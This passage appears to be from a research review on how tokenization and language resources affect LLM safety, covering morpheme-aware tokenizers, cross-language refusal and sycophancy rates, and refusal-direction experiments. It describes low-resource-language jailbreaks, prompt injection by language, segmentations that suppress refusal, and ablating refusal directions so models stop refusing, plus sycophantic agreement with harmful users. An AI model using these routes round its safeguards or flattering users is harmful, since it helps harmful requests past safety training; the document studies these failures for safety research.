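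Fanar uses a related method called MorphBPE. According to Alakeel and colleagues, MorphBPE aligns BPE's merges with morphemes, using boundaries from Farasa and from texts segmented by linguists. They describe it as the only morpheme-aware method so far used in a large language model. Arabic poses a further difficulty because a word's root is often not a continuous piece of text. The root k-t-b ("write") becomes "maktūb" ("written") when a pattern adds sounds before and between its consonants, so cutting "maktūb" into consecutive pieces can't isolate the root.

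For Turkish, *Morpheus* (2026) describes TurkishTokenizer, a 2025 tokenizer that relies more directly on a dictionary. It looks up a word's root and endings and gives each one a token, using the same token for different forms of the same ending. The Turkish plural, for example, is "-ler" in "evler" (houses) but "-lar" in "atlar" (horses), because the vowel has to match the word it's attached to. An ordinary tokenizer treats the two forms as unrelated. If a word isn't in the dictionary, TurkishTokenizer falls back on ordinary subword tokens.

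Rathore and colleagues compared where SuTRA splits words with the morpheme boundaries in their dictionary. The table gives boundary F1 scores, with the average number of tokens per morpheme in parentheses. WordPiece is closely related to BPE.

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Marathi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.482 (1.29) | 0.470 (1.23) | 0.591 (1.13) |
| WordPiece | 0.411 (1.21) | 0.527 (1.30) | 0.596 (1.17) |
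| Unigram | 0.439 (1.31) | 0.617 (1.26) | 0.669 (1.14) |
| SuTRA | 0.586 (1.41) | 0.508 (1.76) | 0.584 (1.45) |

Rathore and colleagues appear to have swapped the Marathi F1 scores of Unigram and SuTRA, because the precision of 0.354 and recall of 0.898 they report for SuTRA give an F1 of 0.508. With the scores corrected, SuTRA is the best of the four only in Hindi. The abstract's gain of 14.7 points over BPE is based on the misprinted score, and the largest gain in the corrected table is 10.4 points, in Hindi. SuTRA also uses more tokens per morpheme than BPE in all three languages, although they conclude that it doesn't increase fertility.

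Even the Hindi result may be too favourable, because SuTRA learned its boundaries from the same dictionary that was used to score it. A language model, not a linguist, checked the dictionary's entries, and some look wrong. For example, "rājīnāmoṃ", a form of a word for a written agreement, is made up of "rājī" (agreed) and "nāmā" (document), but the dictionary splits it into the syllables "rā" + "jī" + "nā" + "moṃ".

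SuTRA seems to keep roots more stable than BPE. Rathore and colleagues made small changes to 10,000 words per language, such as typing errors or different endings, and measured how much the tokens covering the root changed. In Hindi, SuTRA scored 0.042 and BPE scored 0.228, where lower is better.

### Effects on model quality

To test whether better token boundaries improve model performance, Rathore and colleagues trained small translation models that were identical except for the tokenizer. They scored the translations with chrF2, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

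| Tokenizer | Hindi to Marathi | Marathi to Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 24.6 | 36.6 |
| WordPiece | 30.4 | 27.2 |
| Unigram | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| SuTRA | 30.0 | 38.8 |

SuTRA scored best in one translation direction and just behind WordPiece in the other. The average improvement of 8.08 points given in the abstract is relative to the mean of six other tokenizers, two of which matched morphemes poorly. The improvement over BPE alone is 3.8 points. The other tokenizers' scores also vary a lot with translation direction, which suggests that results from such small models are noisy.

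Rathore and colleagues also tested how well a simple linear model could predict a whole word's embedding from the embeddings of its pieces. In Hindi, SuTRA's pieces explained 45% of the variance, compared with 33% for BPE's. In Marathi and Gujarati, the two were nearly equal at about 46%. More flexible models, however, predicted better from SuTRA's pieces in all three languages.

Alakeel and colleagues found no consistent relationship between where a tokenizer splits Arabic words and a model's ability to form them. They gave seven chat models a root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word. Some of the roots were invented, so the models couldn't have memorized those answers. On those, GPT-4o got 97% right, GPT-4 92%, Fanar 52%, Qwen3 30%, ALLaM 20% and Llama 3 10%. GPT-4 scored far higher than ALLaM, although GPT-4's tokenizer breaks Arabic words into the most pieces and ALLaM's keeps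 the most morphemes whole.

This result shows that a model can learn Arabic word formation without good token boundaries. Good boundaries could still help, since the seven models also differ in size, training data and ability to follow instructions, which could hide a benefit. Fanar did better than every other model except OpenAI's two, and its tokenizer may have contributed to that.

Other studies also have mixed results. *Morpheus* cites a 2023 comparison of five Turkish tokenizers in which the morphological one was competitive with the standard ones. Altinok reports that morpheme-level tokens help in some Turkish tasks, but that single characters are competitive for finding names in text. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) also examines whether morpheme boundaries or other properties of a tokenizer matter more, and its subtitle refers to "the Dominance of Unigram over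 BPE and Morphological Alignment".

In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that agreement with morpheme boundaries doesn't consistently predict how well a model performs. Meister also trained models that differed only in their tokenizers. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary and how predictable its token sequences were ranked among the properties that correlated most strongly with how well a model predicted text, with correlations of up to 0.80. Accuracy on specific tasks was related to other properties, such as how the tokenizer split numbers.

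Lower fertility has a clearer benefit, but much of it comes from fitting more text into the same number of tokens. Regmi and colleagues trained three models with 268 million parameters on English and Nepali text. They measured prediction error in bits per byte, which is comparable across tokenizers because it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. With the same number of training tokens, the model with the better rule for vowel signs had 4.43% lower error on Nepali than the one with the letters-only rule. It was also trained on about three times as much Nepali text, since each token covered more of it. When a third model with the letters-only rule was trained on as much text as the better one, using 1.59 times the compute, the gap shrank to 0.65%. With only one training run per model, a gap that small could be due to chance.

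### Adding tokens to existing models

Training a large model from scratch with a new tokenizer is expensive, so developers sometimes add tokens to an existing model instead, which is called vocabulary expansion. They choose the new tokens, give each one a starting embedding, and then briefly train the model to use them.

The usual way to choose new tokens is to run BPE for longer on text in the target language. Mehta and colleagues instead look for words that the model already rebuilds from pieces. They use Kaplan and colleagues' test, which checks whether the model can repeat a word from the hidden state at its last piece. Each word that passes becomes a token, and a mapping learned from the existing tokens turns that hidden state into the new token's embedding.

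Mehta and colleagues noticed that models also rebuild parts of words before the whole word. Given the name "Layla" as "L" + "ay" + "la", a model rebuilt "Lay" in its first layer and the full name by the fifth. Their method, FragMend, therefore adds parts of words as tokens, as well as whole words. From 1,000 samples of text, it found two to three times as many new tokens as the version limited to whole words and made the encoding up to three times as efficient in languages such as Burmese.

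The researchers tested the expanded models on topic classification, reading comprehension and text prediction. In Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, FragMend performed as well as the whole-word version while using fewer tokens. In Odia and Burmese, it performed slightly worse. The method worked poorly in languages the model didn't officially support, probably because the model rebuilds fewer of their words. High-resource languages in Latin script, including Hungarian, gained little efficiency, which suggests that Qwen3's tokenizer already handles them fairly well.

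Which tokens developers add to a tokenizer can matter much more than how many tokens it splits a text into. When Mehta and colleagues removed new tokens shorter than three characters, reading comprehension scores in Odia rose from 49.0% to 62.5%, while the number of tokens in the text changed by about 1%.

### Byte-level models

Some models read the bytes of the text directly instead of using a subword tokenizer. Each string then has only one possible input sequence, so it can't be split in a different way. Researchers can still test whether refusal carries over to misspellings and translations, because both change the bytes.

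Byte-level models, however, need more steps per word for some scripts than for others. In the FLORES-200 sentences, a Nepali word averages about 18 bytes, including spaces and punctuation, and an English word about 6. A byte-level model would therefore need about three times as many steps per word for Nepali, while GPT-4o's tokenizer needs less than twice as many tokens per word for Nepali as for English.

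Alqahtani and colleagues argue that byte-level models must still find structure in text on their own. They also point out that the longer sequences make training and use take more compute. One design, the Byte Latent Transformer, reduces the compute by grouping bytes into patches, with boundaries that depend on how hard the next byte is to predict. This is again a form of segmentation, but the system sets the boundaries itself and doesn't need a fixed vocabulary.

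A byte-level model has to build every word from small pieces, as an ordinary model does with text split into characters, but it has done so throughout its training. It should therefore be unaffected if refusal weakens because the pieces are unfamiliar, but the problem could remain if the cause is that building words from pieces is unreliable.

### What these studies leave open about refusal

These studies tested translation, word formation, topic classification, reading comprehension and text prediction, but none measured refusal. Many of the models were also unsuitable for a refusal test. Rathore and colleagues' translation models and Regmi and colleagues' small language models had no safety training, so they had not learned to refuse.

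Better performance on these tasks doesn't imply better refusal. In the English experiments by Wolf and colleagues, selected segmentations suppressed the refusal signal, while the request's topic remained about as easy to detect as under random splitting. A model could therefore still classify topics well after vocabulary expansion but refuse less often. Better comprehension could also raise the unsafe-response rate by making harmful answers more useful.

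The effect of better token boundaries on refusal is also uncertain. If refusal depends on particular tokens, a tokenizer that keeps a root's tokens the same across its forms might help a model refuse requests containing forms that were missing from its safety data. This should matter less if refusal depends on the word the model rebuilds from those tokens, at least for words it already rebuilds well.

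Researchers could use vocabulary expansion to test directly whether refusal depends on how text is split into tokens. They could add Gujarati tokens to a safety-trained model and compare its answers to the same harmful requests before and after. The text would stay the same while the number of tokens changed. They would also need a control model that receives the same additional training without the new tokens, because further training on harmless text can itself weaken refusal. As with the segmentation tests, it would help to measure comprehension on the same requests.

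## Comparisons across languages: is refusal weaker where words are split more?

If refusal weakens whenever a model has to build words from many tokens, models should refuse less in languages with high fertility, even when the text is in its canonical segmentation. Researchers have tested safety behaviour in dozens of languages, but few also measured fertility, and languages that differ in fertility usually differ in many other ways.

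### Matched requests in English and other languages

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 the same prompts in ten languages. Human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. One model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7% (the institutes anonymized the results). Most languages scored slightly below English, and all stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of it. In French the gap was only about one point. On privacy, English scored lower than some other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

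The institutes ran these tests no later than February 2025, so the models are old. A later study, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), found that translating a harmful request into a language with little training text now rarely produces a harmful answer. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

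Other recent tests found much larger gaps. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built about 1,000 test prompts for each of ten African languages, half of them harmful, with English versions of the same prompts. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the responses two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well they handled the risk and one for their linguistic quality. The table shows seven of the ten models they compared.

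| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Linguistic quality, African languages | Linguistic quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
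| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score was about 2 points lower outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 44 points lower. The judge model comes from the same developer as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score, but human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels in the three languages they checked.

These scores are not refusal rates, because they also cover harmless prompts, where a good response is a helpful one. Azime and colleagues also told the judge not to count a response as safe if it avoided harm only by being incoherent. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and found many cases of it in the African languages. Across all ten models, those that lost the most linguistic quality also tended to lose the most safety (rank correlation about 0.9). The scoring rule explains part of this correlation, but a model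 that writes a language badly probably reads it badly too, so much of the safety gap may be a gap in language ability.

### When incomprehension looks like safety

Most safety tests don't penalize incoherent responses, so a model can look safe in a language it hardly understands. To check for this in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked native speakers whether each response was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The results are based on a sample of 120 responses per model and language, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Each table cell gives the percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order.

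| Model | Refused | Answered harmfully | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Aya-101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

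Judged by harmful answers alone, Qwen3-32B would seem far safer in Yoruba than in English. In fact it almost never refused in Yoruba and understood only 8% of the requests. If a harmful answer requires understanding, the unsafe-response rate U is a product of two things:

$$U = C \times H$$

Qwen3-32B understood 99% of the English requests and answered about 13% of those harmfully. In Yoruba, it understood 8%, or about ten requests out of 120, and answered about one of those harmfully. Ten requests are far too few to estimate the rate of harmful answers, so the test provides almost no information about whether Qwen would refuse a Yoruba request that it understood.

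GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of a model that understood requests and still didn't refuse them. Its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its unsafe-response rate rose from 18% to 41%, although it understood at least 72% of the Yoruba requests. It probably didn't understand Yoruba better than English, even though the table gives its English comprehension rate as only 50%. That rate is close to the 53% of English requests it didn't refuse, so the annotators may have counted many of its English refusals as failures to understand.

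The formula also does not always hold. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%. It sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and annotators may have marked a repeated insult as harmful.

Gemini 2.0 Flash kept most of its refusals in Yoruba, refusing 69% of prompts in English and 55% in Yoruba. The abstract contrasts refusal rates of up to 69% in English with rates as low as 0% in Yoruba, but these figures come from different models. The models that refused nothing in Yoruba had refused between 5% and 38% of prompts in English.

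Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English and uses the same alphabet, so tokenizers probably split it much less than many other low-resource languages, though Anyanwu and colleagues didn't measure this. Yet Qwen3-32B's unsafe-response rate rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 16% to 31%. This suggests that safety can weaken considerably without a large increase in splitting. Llama-3.3-70B refused about as often in both languages, so most of its increase came from requests that it answered harmlessly in English but harmfully in Pidgin.

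A model can also have a higher refusal rate because it doesn't understand the prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no extra tuning appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. A judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports higher refusal rates in low-resource languages such as Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, which is the opposite of what the fertility explanation predicts. But those refusals may also partly reflect the models' weak ability in these languages.

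*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates refusals from misunderstandings in models that can call external tools. It examines their responses to harmful requests when they made no tool call. For Qwen-2.5-3B, real refusals made up 22.2% of these responses in Lao and 20.0% in Haitian Creole. In most of the others, the model misunderstood the request or avoided the language. Larger models weren't uniformly safer. Gemma-4-31B answered harmfully without a tool call in up to 24.5% of cases, most often in Igbo, while Qwen-3.5-27B never did.

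### Results for Kazakh, Korean and Japanese

Kazakh builds long words from many endings, so it is a natural test case for the fertility explanation. For *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 5,717 prompts in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001. The researchers conclude that the prompts reveal safety gaps that English tests miss, but they didn't run the prompts in English, so refusal rates in the two languages can't be compared.

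Many of the prompts are harmless, such as questions about whom to talk to about wanting to hurt oneself and whether it is normal to feel dizzy when standing up, so the figure isn't evidence of weak refusal either. GPT-4o refused 5.5% of the prompts about family problems, where a supportive answer is usually right, and 53.8% of those about regulated goods and illegal activities. It refused 50.5% of the health prompts, but the detector searched for keywords and counted safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals, so it might also have counted advice to see a doctor.

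Every prompt in the collection has an English translation, so a matched comparison would be easy to run. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses this design with 100 pairs of English and Somali prompts.

Korean and Japanese also attach many endings to words. Vij and colleagues found the largest weaknesses in these languages in tests of prompt injection, in which part of the input is written to override the model's instructions. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean team looked at 127 cases in which the Korean and English responses differed in content. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in the other 29.

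These tests mainly measure which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, not whether it refuses harmful requests. On a small set of questions about private and sensitive information, one model gave acceptable responses 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of about one response.

The automated judge can also create a gap in measured refusal rates between languages. Human annotators counted 152 refusals among one model's 400 responses to another set of Japanese prompts, but the judge recognized only 67 of them, which would have put the refusal rate at 17% instead of 38%. For the second model, it recognized 150 of 224. In Farsi, models often explained themselves before declining, and the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of a response. If a judge recognizes refusals more reliably in English, refusal will look weaker in other languages even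 when models refuse just as often.

Models also don't always answer in the language of the request. In one Japanese test, 62% of responses were in English. A model that switches to English can open with the stock refusals it learned in English, so its refusal rate is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it answers in Japanese.

### The study that links fertility to safety behaviour

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, make the most direct case that fertility weakens safety training. They tested six chat models with 7 to 24 billion parameters for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. The tests covered 38 languages and 33 topics, with 150 prompts for each topic in each language, or about 1.1 million tests across all six models.

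The models didn't write any answers. For each prompt, the researchers supplied two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, and calculated how probable the model found each. In one example, a user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. The score of a reply y to a prompt x is the log-probability of the whole reply divided by N, its number of tokens:

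$$\text{score}(x, y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

A prompt counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher score. This method avoids judging broken text in languages that a model writes badly. Shah and colleagues sorted the languages into 19 high-resource languages (including Turkish and Korean), 14 low-resource languages (such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu), and five "zero-shot" languages that are almost absent from instruction-tuning data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The table gives the share of prompts that counted as sycophantic for each model.

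| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. But a model that understood nothing and chose at random would score 50%, so a rise toward 50% may simply mean that it understood less. Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the prompts and otherwise behaves as it does in high-resource languages, where its rate is s. Its rate would then be

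$$(1-g)\,s + 0.5\,g$$

Guessing would explain Qwen's rise from 26.3% to 45.2% only if it guessed on about 80% of the zero-shot prompts. Llama would need to guess on 43% and Gemma on 55%. There is no evidence that the models guessed this often, but the rates alone can't rule it out.

Shah and colleagues report rates above 70% for several models on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. This could be real agreement with the user, or the agreeing replies may repeat more of the prompt. In an example about forms of government, the agreeing reply reuses "strict authoritarian governments" and "messy democracies" from the prompt, and the other reply uses neither phrase. Repeated text is easy for language models to predict, so a model could prefer the agreeing reply without understanding it.

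Tokenization also affects the score directly, because N counts tokens. Suppose the agreeing reply has a total log-probability of −60 over 20 tokens, an average of −3, and the other reply has −70 over 28 tokens, an average of −2.5. The model then counts as preferring the other reply. If a different tokenizer split the agreeing reply into 30 tokens and its total stayed the same, its average would be −2 and it would score higher. Splitting can therefore change the result even when the total probabilities stay the same.

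The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about as large on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on topics such as technology. Shah and colleagues think safety training failed to give extra protection where it matters most. Poor comprehension would have the same effect, since a model that can't understand a prompt can't tell whether it is about tax evasion or diet. If refusal training in particular had failed to carry over, we would expect a clearly larger gap on the safety-critical topics.

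Only four of the 33 topics are safety-critical, so the overall rates mostly measure how readily models agree with opinions. A model's preference between two supplied replies may also differ from what it would write. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested refusal in Indian languages with persuasive harmful prompts, and Sarvam-M clearly refused only 18.9% of the prompts on average.

### Whether the evidence for fertility is causal

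Shah and colleagues computed the rank correlation between fertility and sycophancy across languages for each model. They plot the results in an appendix but do not give the coefficients in the text. They describe the correlation as strongly positive for general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but say that fertility and sycophancy are decoupled in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M.

A correlation like this can arise even if fertility has no effect. Let R be a language's sycophancy rate, D the amount of training data in that language and F its fertility, and suppose that

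$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 F + \varepsilon$$

If researchers leave out D, the slope they find for fertility is not β₂ but

$$\beta_2 + \beta_1 \delta$$

where δ is the average change in D when F rises by one. More data probably reduces sycophancy, so β₁ is negative. Languages with high fertility tend to have less data, so δ is negative too. Their product is positive, which makes fertility seem harmful even if β₂ is zero.

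Shah and colleagues ran a regression using resource tier, language family and script, but left out fertility. Adding family and script raised the share of variance explained from 32–72% to 61–91%, depending on the model. They take this as evidence that the structure of a language matters. But 13 of the 38 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, each have a script that no other language in the study uses. If each script has its own variable, the regression can fit these languages perfectly whatever their rates are, so a high coefficient for the Khmer script would show only that the Khmer rate was high.

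The fertility measure is unreliable for the same languages because it counts tokens between spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words. The text between two spaces may be a whole phrase, so fertility comes out very high in three of the five zero-shot languages for reasons unrelated to how finely the tokenizer splits words. Thai, Chinese and Japanese have the same problem but are in the high-resource tier, so the error doesn't always favour the hypothesis.

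The claim of "causal evidence" depends on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Shah and colleagues write that both models have tokenizers built for Indian scripts, but they cite no source for this. They argue that these tokenizers lower fertility in Indian languages, which reduces sycophancy to the level seen in high-resource languages. In Khmer and Lao, where fertility is high, sycophancy rises again. If Sarvam-M reuses another model's tokenizer, its low rates in Indian languages would need a different explanation.

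Even with specialized tokenizers, the comparison wouldn't isolate the tokenizers' effect, because developers who design a vocabulary for Indian languages normally also train on more text in those languages. Shah and colleagues mention specialized training data for Sarvam-M, and in their results section they call training data coverage "the operative variable".

The two models are also evidence against a simple causal link. If lower fertility reduces sycophancy, a better tokenizer should lower both for a language along the same trend, and the correlation within the model should remain. But Shah and colleagues describe the correlation as breaking down in these two models and attribute this to their custom vocabularies.

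*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) shows how much a control for training data can matter, though it didn't study refusal. It measured how strongly a model's activations represent its role as an assistant in 30 languages, and how closely that representation resembles the English one. Fertility, measured in tokens per character, which avoids the problem with spaces, had a rank correlation of −0.755 with strength and −0.875 with similarity to English. After the researchers controlled for each language's share of web text, fertility was no longer significantly related to strength (p = 0.544) but was still related to similarity (p = 0.005). Web share still predicted both.

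So fertility may have an independent effect on some internal measures. But the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, so splitting a word into many pieces that carry little meaning could change these measures without changing what the model does. It's unclear from this whether the correlation with sycophancy would remain under the same control, but Shah and colleagues could check this with their existing data.

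### Separating fertility from training data

One way to separate the two is to compare languages with similar amounts of data but different fertility. Azime and colleagues list how much text each of their languages has in a large web collection, and the amounts are nearly equal for Shona (266 MB), isiZulu (257 MB), Igbo (251 MB) and Yoruba (239 MB). Shona and isiZulu attach many prefixes and suffixes to a word, while Igbo and Yoruba words are mostly short. If higher fertility weakens refusal, models should refuse less in Shona and isiZulu than in Igbo and Yoruba, provided they understand all four languages equally well. Azime and colleagues average their safety scores over the ten languages and don't make this comparison. The comparison would require measuring fertility directly, because the dotted letters and tone marks of Igbo and Yoruba can also add tokens.

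The languages in Shah and colleagues' study would allow a similar test. Turkish and Vietnamese are both in the high-resource tier and use Latin letters, but Turkish expresses far more grammar within each word. Assamese and Bengali are closely related and share a script, but Assamese is in the zero-shot tier and Bengali is in the low-resource tier. If the tokenizer is what matters, Sarvam-M should treat Assamese much more like Bengali than like Khmer.

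Researchers can also keep the language fixed and compare models. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) notes that Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Apertus use the same tokenizer, although different developers trained them. Their fertility is therefore identical in every language, and any differences between their refusal rates in Hungarian or Finnish would have to come from something else, such as training data. This comparison would show how much refusal can vary when fertility stays the same. To find the effect of fertility, researchers would need models with the same training but different tokenizers.

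Azime and colleagues' results include something close to the first kind of comparison. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B is Qwen3.5 4B with further training on African languages. Such training usually keeps the original tokenizer, so fertility probably stayed the same. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B had a safety score of 50.6 in the African languages, compared with 36.0 for the original. When Azime and colleagues then fine-tuned it on their own prompts, paired with refusals or helpful answers, its score rose from 50.5 to 73.9, and the gap to English shrank from 20 points to 9. Shah and colleagues write that an inefficient tokenizer "permanently caps the safety potential of a language". If such a cap exists, these models were still well below it, since more training raised their scores so much.

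None of the refusal studies described here compares languages with equal data but different fertility, or changes the tokenizer while keeping the training the same. Regmi and colleagues point out that when a flawed tokenizer rule splits a language too finely, the result looks like a shortage of data, and developers may spend scarce money collecting text that can't fix it. Developers could make the opposite mistake with refusal. If a model refuses too little in Kazakh because it has seen few Kazakh refusals, a new tokenizer alone won't teach it to refuse.

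## Internal measurements across languages: is harm recognized but not refused?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm in Yoruba, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Wolf and colleagues used probes and steering tests to compare different segmentations of one string, and the same methods can help show which of these happened across languages.

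### Refusal directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language. They translated English prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in one language, then removed that direction from the model's hidden states while the model responded to 572 harmful requests in another language. If the two languages share a refusal direction, the model should stop refusing.

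Removing the English direction sharply reduced refusal in every language where the model normally refuses. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. In the three models tested with them, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse was close to or above 90%. Adding a direction increased refusal. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B refused every harmful request in most languages, and in Yoruba the share it didn't refuse fell from 58% to 28%.

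The directions were also roughly parallel across languages. Yet the models didn't refuse equally often. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each prompt i, it is

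$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where aᵢ is the average distance from the prompt's hidden state to the others in its own group, and bᵢ is the average distance to those in the other group. The average over all prompts is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

In Llama, the score was 0.496 for English and between 0.218 and 0.317 for the four other languages reported. But of those four, Yoruba had the highest score and German the lowest, even though Llama failed to refuse only 3.5% of the German requests. So the score doesn't explain why refusal is so much weaker in Yoruba than in German.

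### Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each language that the model didn't refuse, before and after removing a refusal direction taken from one of the languages.

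| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions had large effects on most targets. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and removing it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusal don't reliably affect refusal anywhere. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the share in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, 63% of the largest possible rise.

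A weak effect may also come from a poor estimate of the direction. Wang and colleagues computed directions only from harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, and Ivanova repeated their procedure. If a model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, there are few such prompts from which to estimate the direction.

The model separated harmful from harmless prompts far less clearly in the new languages than in English. The silhouette score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Ivanova measured these scores at layer 30, where the English direction works best. The Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at that layer (cosine similarity −0.01) and most similar to it in layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one earlier, around layers 20 to 25. The scores at layer 30 may therefore understate how well the model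 separates Bashkir prompts, though Ivanova doesn't report scores for the later layers.

Bashkir, like Turkish and Kazakh, is a Turkic language that builds long words from many endings, so the fertility explanation would predict its weak separation. But Ivanova reports no fertility figures or other tokenizer measurements. Tajik, which is closely related to Persian and attaches far fewer endings to its words, had nearly as low a score and slightly weaker refusal. Bashkir and Tajik also share the second-lowest rating on a six-level scale of language resources, which could explain both results without any effect of morphology.

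When Ivanova added the English refusal direction, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, less than half the usual level. This suggests that the refusal mechanism still works to some extent in both languages, but the signal that triggers it is usually too weak.

### Evidence that models represent the harm

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that the harm signal exists in low-resource languages but does not lead to refusal. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped by share of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

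To look for the harm signal, they averaged the difference between harmful and harmless prompts over the ten high-resource languages. This gives a single direction **v**. Each prompt then gets a harmfulness score

$$s(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

where **h**(x) is the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They measured separation by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In most languages it was above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above chance. Several languages combined a high AUC with very little refusal.

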